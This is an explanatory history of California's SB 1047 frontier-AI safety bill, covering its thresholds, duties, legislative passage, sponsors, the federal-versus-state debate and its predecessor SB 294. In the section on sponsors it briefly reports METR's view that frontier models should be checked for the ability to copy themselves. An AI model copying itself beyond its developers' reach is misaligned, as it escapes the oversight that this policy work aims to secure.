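# How California's SB 1047 was drafted, amended and passed by the legislature, 2023 to 2024

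## How a bill moves through the California legislature, and what SB 1047 proposed

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to guard against catastrophic harm, such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times before the Assembly passed it on August 28 by 48 votes to 16. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on August 29 by 30 to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

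### What the bill would have regulated

A large language model, such as the GPT-4 model OpenAI released in March 2023, is a file of billions of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the model's output is gibberish. During training, computers feed the model text, have it predict the next word, and then shift the weights slightly toward values that would have made the prediction better. After trillions of predictions, the model can write an essay or working code.

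Every prediction and correction consists of additions and multiplications. Wiener's bill measured a model's size by the total number of these operations, which engineers call FLOP, for floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with decimals. In its final form, the bill applied to a "covered model", one that took more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million to train. A common rule of thumb estimates the count as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion fragments of text would just exceed the threshold by that rule. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so 10,000 of them running constantly at that speed would need nearly four months to reach the threshold. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but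 outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold, so the bill would not have covered GPT-4.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on new data, and it costs far less than the original training. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow instructions and to refuse some dangerous requests. Other people can also fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, which raises the question of who is responsible for the result. Under the bill's final text, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model. If they spent less, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had to consider the harm it might do.

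A developer's control over such copies depends on where the weights are. GPT-4 has closed weights, which means OpenAI keeps the file on computers it controls, and customers send in questions and get back answers. If something goes wrong, OpenAI can cut off a customer or stop running the model. Meta released Llama 2 with open weights in July 2023, so people could download the file, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it. Meta cannot recall those copies. The bill's "full shutdown" duty therefore applied only to copies the developer controls.

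*California Senate Bill 1047*, a page on the tracking site BillSponsor, reproduces the official digest of the final bill, which lists all the duties. Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and preventing critical harm. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and let the state's Attorney General see it. No developer could release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to file statements of compliance and report safety incidents, within 72 hours according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Attorney General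 could sue, and the bill protected employees who reported violations from retaliation.

The bill would also require companies that rent out large computing clusters to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's yearly updates to the definition of a covered model, and a consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers.

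### From introduction to the governor's desk

Most of the rules for passing a bill in California come from the state constitution, as printed in the California State Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California, Article IV* (2017). The legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly. Each two-year session opens in December of an even-numbered year and closes on November 30 of the next even-numbered year. A bill introduced in the first year can continue into the second only if the house where it was introduced passes it by January 31. Neither house may pass an ordinary bill after August 31 of an even-numbered year. SB 1047 was introduced in the second year of the 2023–24 session, so it could not carry over into another year.

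The legislator who carries a bill is its author. In California, an outside organization that proposes a bill and works to pass it is called a sponsor, and the sponsor's name does not appear on the bill. The two houses' joint rules for the session, adopted in the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1* (2023), forbid any line stating that a bill comes at someone else's request. They also require the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyers, to write a digest explaining how the bill would change existing law.

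No committee may hear a bill, and neither house may act on it, until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the house's members vote to waive the rule. For SB 1047 that day was March 9. During this period, the Senate Rules Committee decides which policy committees will examine the bill's merits. On February 14 it assigned SB 1047 to the Committees on Judiciary and on Governmental Organization.

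The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* explains that a bill needs votes from a majority of a committee's whole membership to get out of that committee. An absence therefore has the same effect as a no vote. On April 23 the Governmental Organization Committee passed SB 1047 by 11 to 0 with five members absent, according to the *CA SB1047* page on LegiScan, another bill tracker. The committee had 16 members, so the bill needed nine ayes.

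Before each hearing, the committee's staff write an analysis that explains how the bill would change current law and typically lists its supporters and opponents. The heading of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), for example, gives the dates of the bill's version (March 20) and the hearing (April 2), and marks the bill as "Fiscal: Yes" and "Urgency: No". Legislative staff wrote eleven analyses of SB 1047 before the veto and one after it. Because each covers one dated version of the bill, they are a good guide to what members had in front of them when they voted.

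A bill can be amended at every stage. Author's amendments are changes the author makes on his own initiative, usually before a hearing. Committee amendments are changes a committee asks for as a condition of its vote. Of SB 1047's ten rounds of amendments, four were author's amendments, five followed a committee vote, and the last came on the Assembly floor. These labels describe how a change got into the text and can mislead readers about who wanted it. The August 19 changes count as committee amendments, but Wiener made them in response to advice from the industry.

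After each round of amendments, the state reprints the entire bill, with new words in italics and deleted ones struck through. SB 1047 therefore has ten dated versions besides the original and the final one. The April 16 print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has both "Systems" and "Models" in its title, evidently because the old name is crossed out next to the new one.

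Bills that would cost the state a substantial sum go next to the Appropriations Committee in each house. The committee considers the cost of a bill, and under Senate rules, authors and witnesses discuss policy only if a member asks. The more expensive bills move to the committee's suspense file, a list that it decides in one sitting days or weeks later. The Senate's threshold is $50,000 in any one year from the General Fund, the state's main account, or from private funds, or $150,000 from a special fund. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* list the same figures in the 2021 and 2025–26 editions, which cover the sessions before and after SB 1047's.

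The Assembly's threshold is $150,000 from any fund, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, a column on legislative procedure. Neither threshold is high. A bill that creates a state office, as SB 1047 did until August, can cost more than $50,000 with the office's first employee. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers the state government, called the suspense hearing the legislature's "most secretive and fast-paced", because the chairs dispose of bills quickly and explain little. SB 1047 went through the hearing in May and again in August, and was amended both times.

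Each house must read a bill by title on three separate days. The first reading comes at introduction, the second after the committees have finished, and the third with the debate and vote. Passage takes a majority of all members, which is 21 senators (the California State Senate's one-page chart, *How a Bill Becomes Law in California*, gives the same number) and 41 Assembly members. Urgency bills, which take effect at once, need two-thirds, or 27 and 54. AAUW California's citizens' guide, *The Path of a Bill* (2023), applies the two-thirds requirement to every bill that requires state spending. Among spending bills, however, the constitution applies it only to those that themselves appropriate money from the General Fund, with exceptions for schools and the budget. SB 1047 left the funding of CalCompute to a later budget act, so it could pass the Assembly with 48 votes, which is less than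 two-thirds.

A bill must also be in print and on the internet in its final form for at least 72 hours before the vote. The house can waive this rule only if the governor has declared a state of emergency and two-thirds of its members agree. The Assembly last amended SB 1047 on August 22 and voted on August 28, well over 72 hours later.

When the second house amends a bill, the first house votes again on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. For SB 1047 this vote was more than a formality, because the Assembly had amended the text five times since the Senate passed it in May. After concurrence, staff prepare the enrolled bill, the final text both houses passed, and send it to the governor.

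The governor normally has 12 days to sign or veto a bill. For bills that pass at the end of the session and are in his hands on or after September 1, the deadline is September 30. If he does neither by the deadline, the bill becomes law. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto.

### The calendar of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *2024 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2022) lists deadlines set long in advance, and SB 1047 met them with only days to spare. Senate policy committees had until April 26 to finish with Senate bills that cost money, and SB 1047 cleared its second one on April 23. The Senate Appropriations Committee had until May 17 and acted on May 16. The full Senate had until May 24 and voted on May 21. In the Assembly, the deadlines were July 3 for policy committees, August 16 for the Appropriations Committee and August 23 for floor amendments, and SB 1047 met each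 with one day to spare. Committees that wanted changes had leverage because a bill's author who refused them had almost no time left to find the votes another way.

The table below follows the official history on BillSponsor and includes absences where LegiScan lists them. Votes are listed by the date they took place and amendments by the date of the new text, which can be several days after the committee agreed to them.

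| Date (2024) | Step | Vote or kind of amendment |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Introduction in the Senate | |
| March 20 | First amended text | Author's amendments |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 (2 absent) |
| April 8 | Second amended text | Committee amendments |
| April 16 | Third amended text | Author's amendments |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 (5 absent) |
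| April 30 | Fourth amended text | Author's amendments |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee, to the suspense file | 7–0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee, off the suspense file | 5–0 (2 absent) |
| May 16 | Fifth amended text | Committee amendments |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32–1 (7 absent) |
| June 5 | Sixth amended text | Author's amendments |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 (3 absent) |
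| June 20 | Seventh amended text | Committee amendments |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 (2 absent) |
| July 3 | Eighth amended text | Committee amendments |
| August 7 | Assembly Appropriations Committee, to the suspense file | No count in the history |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee, off the suspense file | 11–3 |
| August 19 | Ninth amended text | Committee amendments |
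| August 22 | Tenth amended text | Floor amendments |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate concurrence | 30–9 |
| September 3 | Enrolled text | |
| September 9 | Presentation to the governor | |

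## Why frontier AI legislation was brought in California

Scott Wiener argued that California should regulate frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models, because the companies that trained them were in the state and he did not expect Congress to act. His office also pointed to California's record of passing technology laws before Congress did. Opponents thought regulation should be left to the federal government, and began making that case the month he introduced the bill.

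### Where the companies were

In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener announced SB 294, an intent bill (one that states what the legislature means to enact later). His office said in its press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, that 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California. Governor Gavin Newsom's office had used almost the same words a week earlier in *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023). Neither release gave a source. In November, state agencies repeated the claim in their *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) and linked on the same page to an Axios story, *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023).

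Axios had counted the American companies in each state on the Forbes AI 50, an annual list of promising AI companies. California had 35, New York four, Texas two and Massachusetts one. Another company was fully remote, and the remaining seven were outside the United States. According to Gunderson Dettmer (2023), a law firm with six clients on the list, Forbes compiled it with two investment firms and considered only privately held companies. So it excluded Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but included companies such as Bayesian Health, which makes software for clinicians and was unlikely to spend $100 million training a model.

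So the "top 50" were 50 promising private companies. The governor's staff kept citing how many of them were in California as the list changed. The number was 32 in the California Governor's Office's *ICYMI* (2025) and 33 in its *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), which did describe the companies as privately held.

The concentration also looks weaker when more companies are counted. Axios put 20 of the best-funded AI companies in San Francisco, which would be 40% of the Forbes 50. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza*, a later article based on data from the research firm PitchBook, put 70 of the 500 most capitalized AI companies there, or 14%. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs* found that nearly a quarter of US postings for generative AI jobs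 in the year to July 2023 were in the Bay Area.

Most of the few companies that could afford to train a model covered by SB 1047 were based in California. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, listed OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Meta in Menlo Park and Google in Mountain View. Senate Judiciary Committee staff cited OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, all from California companies. The main exceptions were Microsoft and Amazon, which are based in the Seattle area and have offices in the Bay Area. Wiener was right about where the industry was, though his statistic was poor evidence for it.

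### Developers outside the state

A California law can apply to a company based elsewhere if the company does business in California. Under the due process clause of the US Constitution, a state's courts can hear a lawsuit against an outside company that deliberately does business in the state, if the suit is related to that business. A Texas developer that sold Californians access to its model would normally meet that test.

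The commerce clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts also read it as a limit on state laws. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders, or place a burden on interstate trade that clearly exceeds the local benefit. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork eaten in California, so the ban mostly affected farms outside the state. The Court held that this alone did not make it unconstitutional.

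A rule against releasing a dangerous model to Californians resembles the pork ban. SB 1047's training duties were legally less certain, because they began before a model existed and the training could take place in another state. A developer that kept its model away from California customers could have argued that the state had no legitimate interest in how the model was trained. No court has ruled on this, since the bill never became law.

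If doing business in California is enough for the state's law to apply, the companies' addresses matter less than Wiener's argument implied. Any large state has customers that a developer would not want to lose. California also had the developers' offices, records and employees, which would have made it easier for the Attorney General to investigate and for the state to protect employees who reported violations.

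### What Congress was doing

The SB 294 press release mentioned two proposals before Congress without naming them. One was probably the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced on September 8, 2023. Under their plan, companies developing models such as GPT-4 would need a license from an independent oversight body, which SB 1047 never required. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. A year later, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* still listed the plan as proposed.

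Four other senators, led by Mitt Romney, published a framework in April 2024 on the use of AI in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, a list close to SB 1047's. They did not introduce a bill based on it until December, after Newsom's veto. The more modest Future of AI Innovation Act would have given a statutory basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department. A Senate committee approved the act in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

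The 2023–24 Congress had many AI bills before it but ended in January 2025 without imposing any safety duties on frontier developers. GWU's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023) described the bills introduced in the first seven months as a "scattered approach" that mixed present harms such as discrimination with the loss of control over AI. Congress also completed two reports, one from the Senate and one from a House task force. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* notes that both describe a tension between reducing risk and staying ahead of China, and that the House report has a chapter on federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

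Wiener's prediction was therefore correct. In 2019, California's legislature had already passed a resolution, SJR 6, urging the president and Congress to adopt a comprehensive AI policy.

### The California precedents

The best-known precedent is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets residents find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. In 2024 Congress had still not passed a general consumer privacy law, but more than a dozen other states had their own, with differing terms. Both sides of the SB 1047 debate could cite this history, supporters as proof that other states follow California and opponents as proof that state laws multiply.

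Wiener carried SB 822, the 2018 net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission had just repealed similar national rules. The Justice Department sued California on the day the governor signed the bill, and industry groups sued too. In January 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block the law, because the commission had given up its authority to impose such rules and so could not stop a state from imposing them. The case is relevant to AI because it shows that a state can sometimes regulate where the federal government has decided not to. It is also an example of the years of litigation a state can expect.

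California's earlier statements on AI safety had no legal force. In January 2017, AI researchers, economists and philosophers met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and produced 23 principles for developing AI. Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking were among those who endorsed them. The legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in ACR 215, a resolution by Kevin Kiley, a Republican Assembly member. When the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described the resolution to members in April 2024, they emphasized the principle of recognizing that the risks of AI may be catastrophic or existential.

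The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* records that ACR 96, which would have renewed the legislature's endorsement of the principles, died in the Senate. AJR 6, which asked the federal government for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, died in the Assembly committee.

Newsom's order on generative AI, Executive Order N-12-23 (State of California, *Executive order*), took effect on September 6, 2023, a week before Wiener announced SB 294. Newsom gave state agencies 60 days to report on how the government could use the technology and what might go wrong. They had to issue guidelines for buying it by January 2024. By March, the state's cybersecurity and threat assessment centers had to analyze how someone might use generative AI against the energy grid, including in ways that could cause mass casualties,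 and brief Newsom in secret.

Newsom listed bioterrorism and cyberattacks among his reasons for the order, two of the dangers that SB 1047 later addressed. But the order gave instructions only to state agencies, not to developers. California needed a statute to regulate private companies, and Newsom promised to work with the legislature on policy. He was also plainly anxious to keep the industry in the state. In the Governor's Office's announcement, he said California was "neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside".

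### The AI bills of 2024

SB 1047 was one of many AI bills before state legislatures in 2024. Early that year, KQED counted roughly 30 in Sacramento, and BSA, a software industry group, counted more than 400 across 44 states. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee received 96 bills that year, 22 of them on AI. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote several of the AI bills, including AB 2930, the main bill on discrimination by automated systems. Wiener had just become chair of the Senate's budget committee, which in KQED's view made him the legislator best placed to pass an ambitious bill and get it funded.

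These are some of the bills in the committee's summary:

| Bill and author | Subject | Who would have had duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan | Fairness of automated systems in important decisions about people | Developers and users of the systems | Died in the Senate |
| AB 2013, Irwin | Disclosure of training data | Developers of generative AI | Became law |
| SB 942, Becker | Ways to identify AI-generated content | Developers of generative AI | Became law |
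| AB 2355, Wendy Carrillo | Labels on political advertisements made with AI | Political committees | Became law |
| SB 926, Wahab | Intimate deepfakes (fake images of real people) made without consent | Anyone who makes and distributes them | Became law |
| SB 1047, Wiener | Catastrophic harm from the largest models | Developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters | Vetoed |

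Most of these bills dealt with a particular use of AI. For example, AB 2930 would have required employers that used software to screen job applicants to assess the system every year and tell applicants about it, regardless of the model's size. SB 926 lets prosecutors charge a person who made and spread a deepfake once it has hurt someone.

SB 1047, by contrast, applied to models based on their size and cost. Its duties began before anyone used a model, and it was meant to protect people from disasters that had not happened. AB 2013 was closer to SB 1047 because it also dealt with developers and training. But a developer can comply with AB 2013 by publishing a description of its data, while SB 1047 could have stopped a model's release.

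### The case for leaving it to Washington

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticized the bill in February 2024 in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. It first objected to the burden on developers. Before training a model, they would have to certify under penalty of perjury that it would not be extremely dangerous, or else follow a nine-step set of rules that ITIF thought entirely impractical. One step was to follow guidance from federal, state, industry and academic sources at once, even if some of it conflicted.

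ITIF argued that a bad California law would slow AI development nationally, because much of the country's frontier development takes place in the state. It also warned that other states tend to imitate California, which could leave each with different safety rules, and that companies might move to another state or abroad. ITIF wanted national standards that would preempt state ones, and it said Wiener was wrong to think federal action unlikely. The Commerce Department had already set up the AI Safety Institute, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was collecting advice on safety standards.

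A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar case to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. Its members included the technology trade groups TechNet and the Software and Information Industry Association. The coalition argued that some AI issues "transcend national borders" and that states should follow federal guidance on them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers to notify the federal government when they trained models that posed a serious risk to national security. The coalition said that SB 1047's new concepts, such as "hazardous capability", would leave developers unsure which standards to follow and add costs without a matching gain in safety. It wanted the legislature to wait until the AI Safety Institute had finished its work, so that California would not add to a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations". Several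 members of Congress also urged federal leadership in letters that August.

The argument for federal rather than state regulation is strongest on national security. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator may need classified information, and federal agencies have far more of it than California's Department of Technology. But states share responsibility for some catastrophic risks. For example, California and the federal government both regulate chemical plants to prevent accidental releases.

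Wiener agreed with his critics that a single federal law would be ideal, but he told KQED that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one. In his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he said that joint action by Congress and the White House was in doubt and that no state was better positioned than California to step in. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, called California a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there.

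That answers the objection about timing better than the one about expertise. The first version of Wiener's bill partly addressed the second by requiring developers to follow NIST's guidance, but the coalition complained that it was unclear which other guidance would count.

The federal measures that ITIF cited as evidence of progress had limited force. NIST's AI standards were voluntary, and the AI Safety Institute could not require companies to test models or delay releases. Biden's executive order was binding, but a later president could revoke it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. Only Congress could enact the preemptive national law that ITIF wanted.

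In April 2024 no other state had a safety law for frontier models, so the objection that companies would face a patchwork of state laws was a prediction. It was reasonable given the hundreds of AI bills pending around the country. The threat that companies would leave California is less persuasive, because a company that left but kept its California customers would still have been doing business in the state.

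The dispute over who should regulate AI has since become a direct conflict between California and the White House. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that sought to preempt state AI laws, partly by having the Justice Department challenge them in court. Newsom attacked it the same day in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (California Governor's Office, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so preemption still depends on Congress and the courts. Newsom signed another AI order in March 2026, and the conflict appears unresolved in late 2026.

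## The 2023 intent bill, SB 294, and the drafting of SB 1047

Wiener first published his plan for frontier models as SB 294, a three-page outline, on September 13, 2023, a day before the legislature adjourned for the year. It would mainly have required AI companies to disclose their safety plans to the state. The full bill, SB 1047, followed on February 7, 2024, and would have specified what precautions the companies had to take. Between the two bills, Wiener found three outside sponsors and, by his own account, got very little advice from the people who later opposed him.

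### How Wiener came to the subject

Wiener represents San Francisco in the Senate. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* a year after the veto, he recalled that people he trusted, including AI lab employees and startup founders, had asked him to talk about AI safety (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He went to dinners and salons where they described the potential benefits and dangers of their work. They worried that the public was relying on unenforceable promises from the labs, and they wanted to explore legislation.

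The New York Times also traced the bill to "A.I. salons" that Wiener attended in San Francisco in 2023, according to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* says that Wiener was discussing AI safety as early as March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

Wiener did not say in the interview who attended the dinners. One organization his staff did name is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC. A team that began there, now a separate nonprofit called METR, tested some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities.

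Senator Scott Wiener's office said it had consulted ARC while developing SB 294. Its press release quotes Christiano as saying that labs could remove most of the risk and keep almost all of the benefit if they had clear policies for spotting early warning signs of dangerous capabilities and reacting to them. SB 294's main requirement was that labs disclose such policies, so ARC's advice probably influenced it. The press release doesn't indicate that Christiano wrote any of the text or worked on SB 1047.

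### One bill number, three subjects

SB 294 began as a housing bill. Wiener introduced it on February 2, 2023, according to the official history in LegiScan's *CA SB294*. The original text, available in CalMatters' *SB 294*, dealt with floor area ratios, which limit a building's floor space relative to the size of its lot. A ratio of 2 allows 20,000 square feet of floor on a 10,000-square-foot lot. State law already set the lowest limits that cities could impose on projects of three to ten homes, and Wiener wanted to extend the rule to larger projects. The bill went to two Senate committees, and neither had voted on it by September.

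On September 13 the Senate suspended its rules and Wiener replaced the entire text of SB 294 with his AI outline. Californians call this a "gut and amend". The deadline for introducing new bills had passed in February, so a legislator who wanted to publish something new in September had to use an existing bill.

It was too late to pass a bill that year, because a bill must be in print for 72 hours before a final vote and, as Werner (2023) reported in *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud*, the session ended for the year on September 14. Wiener therefore wrote an intent bill, which imposed no duties. His office explained that lawmakers sometimes use such bills to collect reactions before writing the full text, and cited a single-payer health care bill in the Assembly as another example. TIME published the news as an exclusive the same day. Wiener said he would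 refine the proposal over the fall and start moving a finished version in January.

That suggested he would put the full AI text into SB 294. Instead, on January 3, 2024, the day the legislature returned, he replaced the outline with a third subject, health insurance. Under the new text, an insurer that refused mental health treatment to someone aged 26 or younger would have to send the case to the state's independent reviewers automatically. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7 on January 29. It was still a health coverage bill when the California Assembly Committee on Health (2024) heard it in June. The Assembly Appropriations Committee stopped it on August 15, the same day it approved SB 1047.

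The official history gives no reason for the switch, but legislative deadlines may explain it. SB 294 was introduced in 2023, so it would die unless the Senate passed it by January 31, 2024. An AI bill under that number would have had four weeks to get through the policy committees, the Appropriations Committee and the Senate floor, and the text was apparently not ready. A bill introduced in February had until late May to pass the Senate.

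Wiener seems to have reused SB 294 to revive an earlier bill of his. CalMatters' *SB 238* shows that the earlier bill, which had the same title as the new SB 294, had stalled in committee on September 1, 2023. The AI outline never came to a vote. Later summaries that describe the outline as a bill the legislature failed to pass, including a 2026 update to Werner's article, do not account for the change of subject.

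### What the outline contained

Wiener began with what frontier models could already do, such as pass the bar exam and write working computer code, and with the good they might do in fields like medicine and education. He then warned that people might use them for automated cybercrime, large propaganda campaigns or the design of biological weapons. Even experts could not fully explain how the models worked or predict what the next ones would do. Advances in AI might also speed up further advances, so he thought the legislature should act before the harm occurred. But he also warned that safety rules could concentrate power in a few corporations or make useful technology more expensive.

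SB 294 outlined rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Wiener intended the threshold to cover only the most advanced models, but left the number for the legislature or a state agency to choose. Akin's *California Senate Bill 294* (2023), a note for the law firm's clients, pointed out that he had not defined "frontier" models either. SB 1047 later used the number from President Biden's executive order on AI, which was published nearly seven weeks after the outline.

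A company that wanted to train a model with more computation than any before it might have to give the state a plan describing the risks, the safeguards, the tests, and how often the company ran the tests. The plan would also say whether the current safeguards would be inadequate above some level of capability, and how the company would improve them. For example, a lab might report that it regularly tested whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, and that it would delay the release if it could. The state could ask for evidence before training, at checkpoints during a very large training run, and at intervals afterward. The later checks mattered because better tools and fine-tuning can give an old model new abilities.

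A public body would review the plans and could audit a lab whose analysis was unsatisfactory. Wiener did not say whether this would be a new or existing agency.

**Security and liability.** Developers would have to protect their models from skilled attackers, including foreign governments. They would also be liable if their failure to take proper precautions led to significant harm. If a criminal used a model in a cyberattack that the developer should have foreseen, and the developer had released the model without safeguards, the two could share the liability. Developers might also have to keep records so that investigators could work out what part a model had played.

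Know-your-customer rules require banks to check who their customers are, partly to prevent money laundering. Wiener wanted similar rules for companies that rent out enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Otherwise, a hostile group could anonymously train a dangerous model on rented machines.

**Jobs and inequality.** The outline mentioned further steps to keep AI from worsening inequality and job losses, but gave no details.

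The last item was CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener's office said would belong to the state's university system. The idea came from Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud, a federal program to give academics computing power and data they could not afford. Wiener proposed a state version focused on safety research.

Universities had fallen far behind the companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, quotes a Washington Post report that Meta was aiming to buy 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics three. Closing that gap with a public cluster would require a great deal of state money, and neither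 the outline nor SB 1047 provided any.

### The three sponsors

Wiener's office named no sponsors in September, but its February press release for SB 1047, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, listed three.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety, was concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so they had already endorsed the premise of a bill that was likely to cover their companies.

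In its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the center quoted METR's view that developers now needed to check models more capable than GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. METR thought it was "no longer obvious" that such models would lack these abilities. The center wanted the law to require these checks.

Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power, told the committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things needed for AI. These companies also owned businesses that competed with their customers. A cloud company could therefore give a better price to a startup it had invested in than to that startup's rivals.

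SB 1047 addressed this with rules on prices. Companies that sold access to covered models or large computing clusters would have to publish uniform prices and could not discriminate unlawfully between customers. The version before the committee in April would have let cluster operators make exceptions for public bodies, universities and noncommercial research. Teri Olle, the group's director, also praised CalCompute as a way to open up a market dominated by a handful of corporations.

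Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, an organization of young people, while she was in high school. She said the bill would protect "our generation and future generations of Californians", and was pleased that young people had contributed to it. In its letter to the committee, the group asked for much the same things as the Center for AI Safety did in its own: testing before release, cybersecurity, limits on harmful uses and monitoring afterward. No part of the bill dealt with young people in particular, so the group's contribution seems to have been the support of people who would live with AI for longer than most legislators.

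The alliance helps explain why a bill about catastrophes also regulated the price of cloud computing. The price rules were not in the September outline, although Wiener had mentioned the danger of concentrated power. They first appeared in February, along with a sponsor whose main argument was for fair prices. They are the part of SB 1047 most likely to have come from a particular sponsor, though this is an inference from the timing. CalCompute and the know-your-customer rules were in print before Wiener's office announced any sponsors.

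### Who drafted SB 1047

The official record does not show who wrote which parts. Only Wiener's name appears on the introduced bill, and the legislature's rules forbid naming a sponsor there. Sponsors in California often supply draft language, which the Legislative Counsel's lawyers put into legal form. According to the documentary maker, Wiener published the intent bill to gather support from co-sponsors. This account fits the order of events, but it does not show which sponsor wrote which clause, or whether the sponsors were already helping him in September.

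Wiener gave the most detailed account of these months in the *Scaling Laws* interview. He said he texted a link to the outline to venture capitalists, senior technology people and others, including some he expected to dislike it, and asked to meet them. "You could hear a pin drop," he said. He blamed the silence on how busy they were.

He then put SB 1047 together and sent drafts to several people before introducing it. Some did not respond, and others said it looked reasonable, though some of those later opposed the bill. He declined to name any of them, so outsiders cannot check this part of the story.

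Wiener was also defending himself against the accusation, which Frazier and colleagues had just discussed, that he drafted the bill in secret and listened to only one side of the safety debate. The public record supports part of his defense. The outline was in print for almost four months before he replaced it, and he asked for comments from inside and outside the industry in his press release. But publishing an outline does not show that he consulted critics as closely as supporters. The press release mentions experts in industry and academia but identifies only ARC as having been consulted.

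Wiener also said in the interview that the outline was "largely consistent" with SB 1047. This is true of the topics, since nearly everything in the outline except the item on jobs and inequality has a counterpart in the bill. But the burden on developers was very different.

Under the outline in SB 294, a company would mostly have told the state what it was doing about safety. SB 1047 would have required the company to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that would make it much easier to cause the kinds of disaster the bill was meant to prevent.

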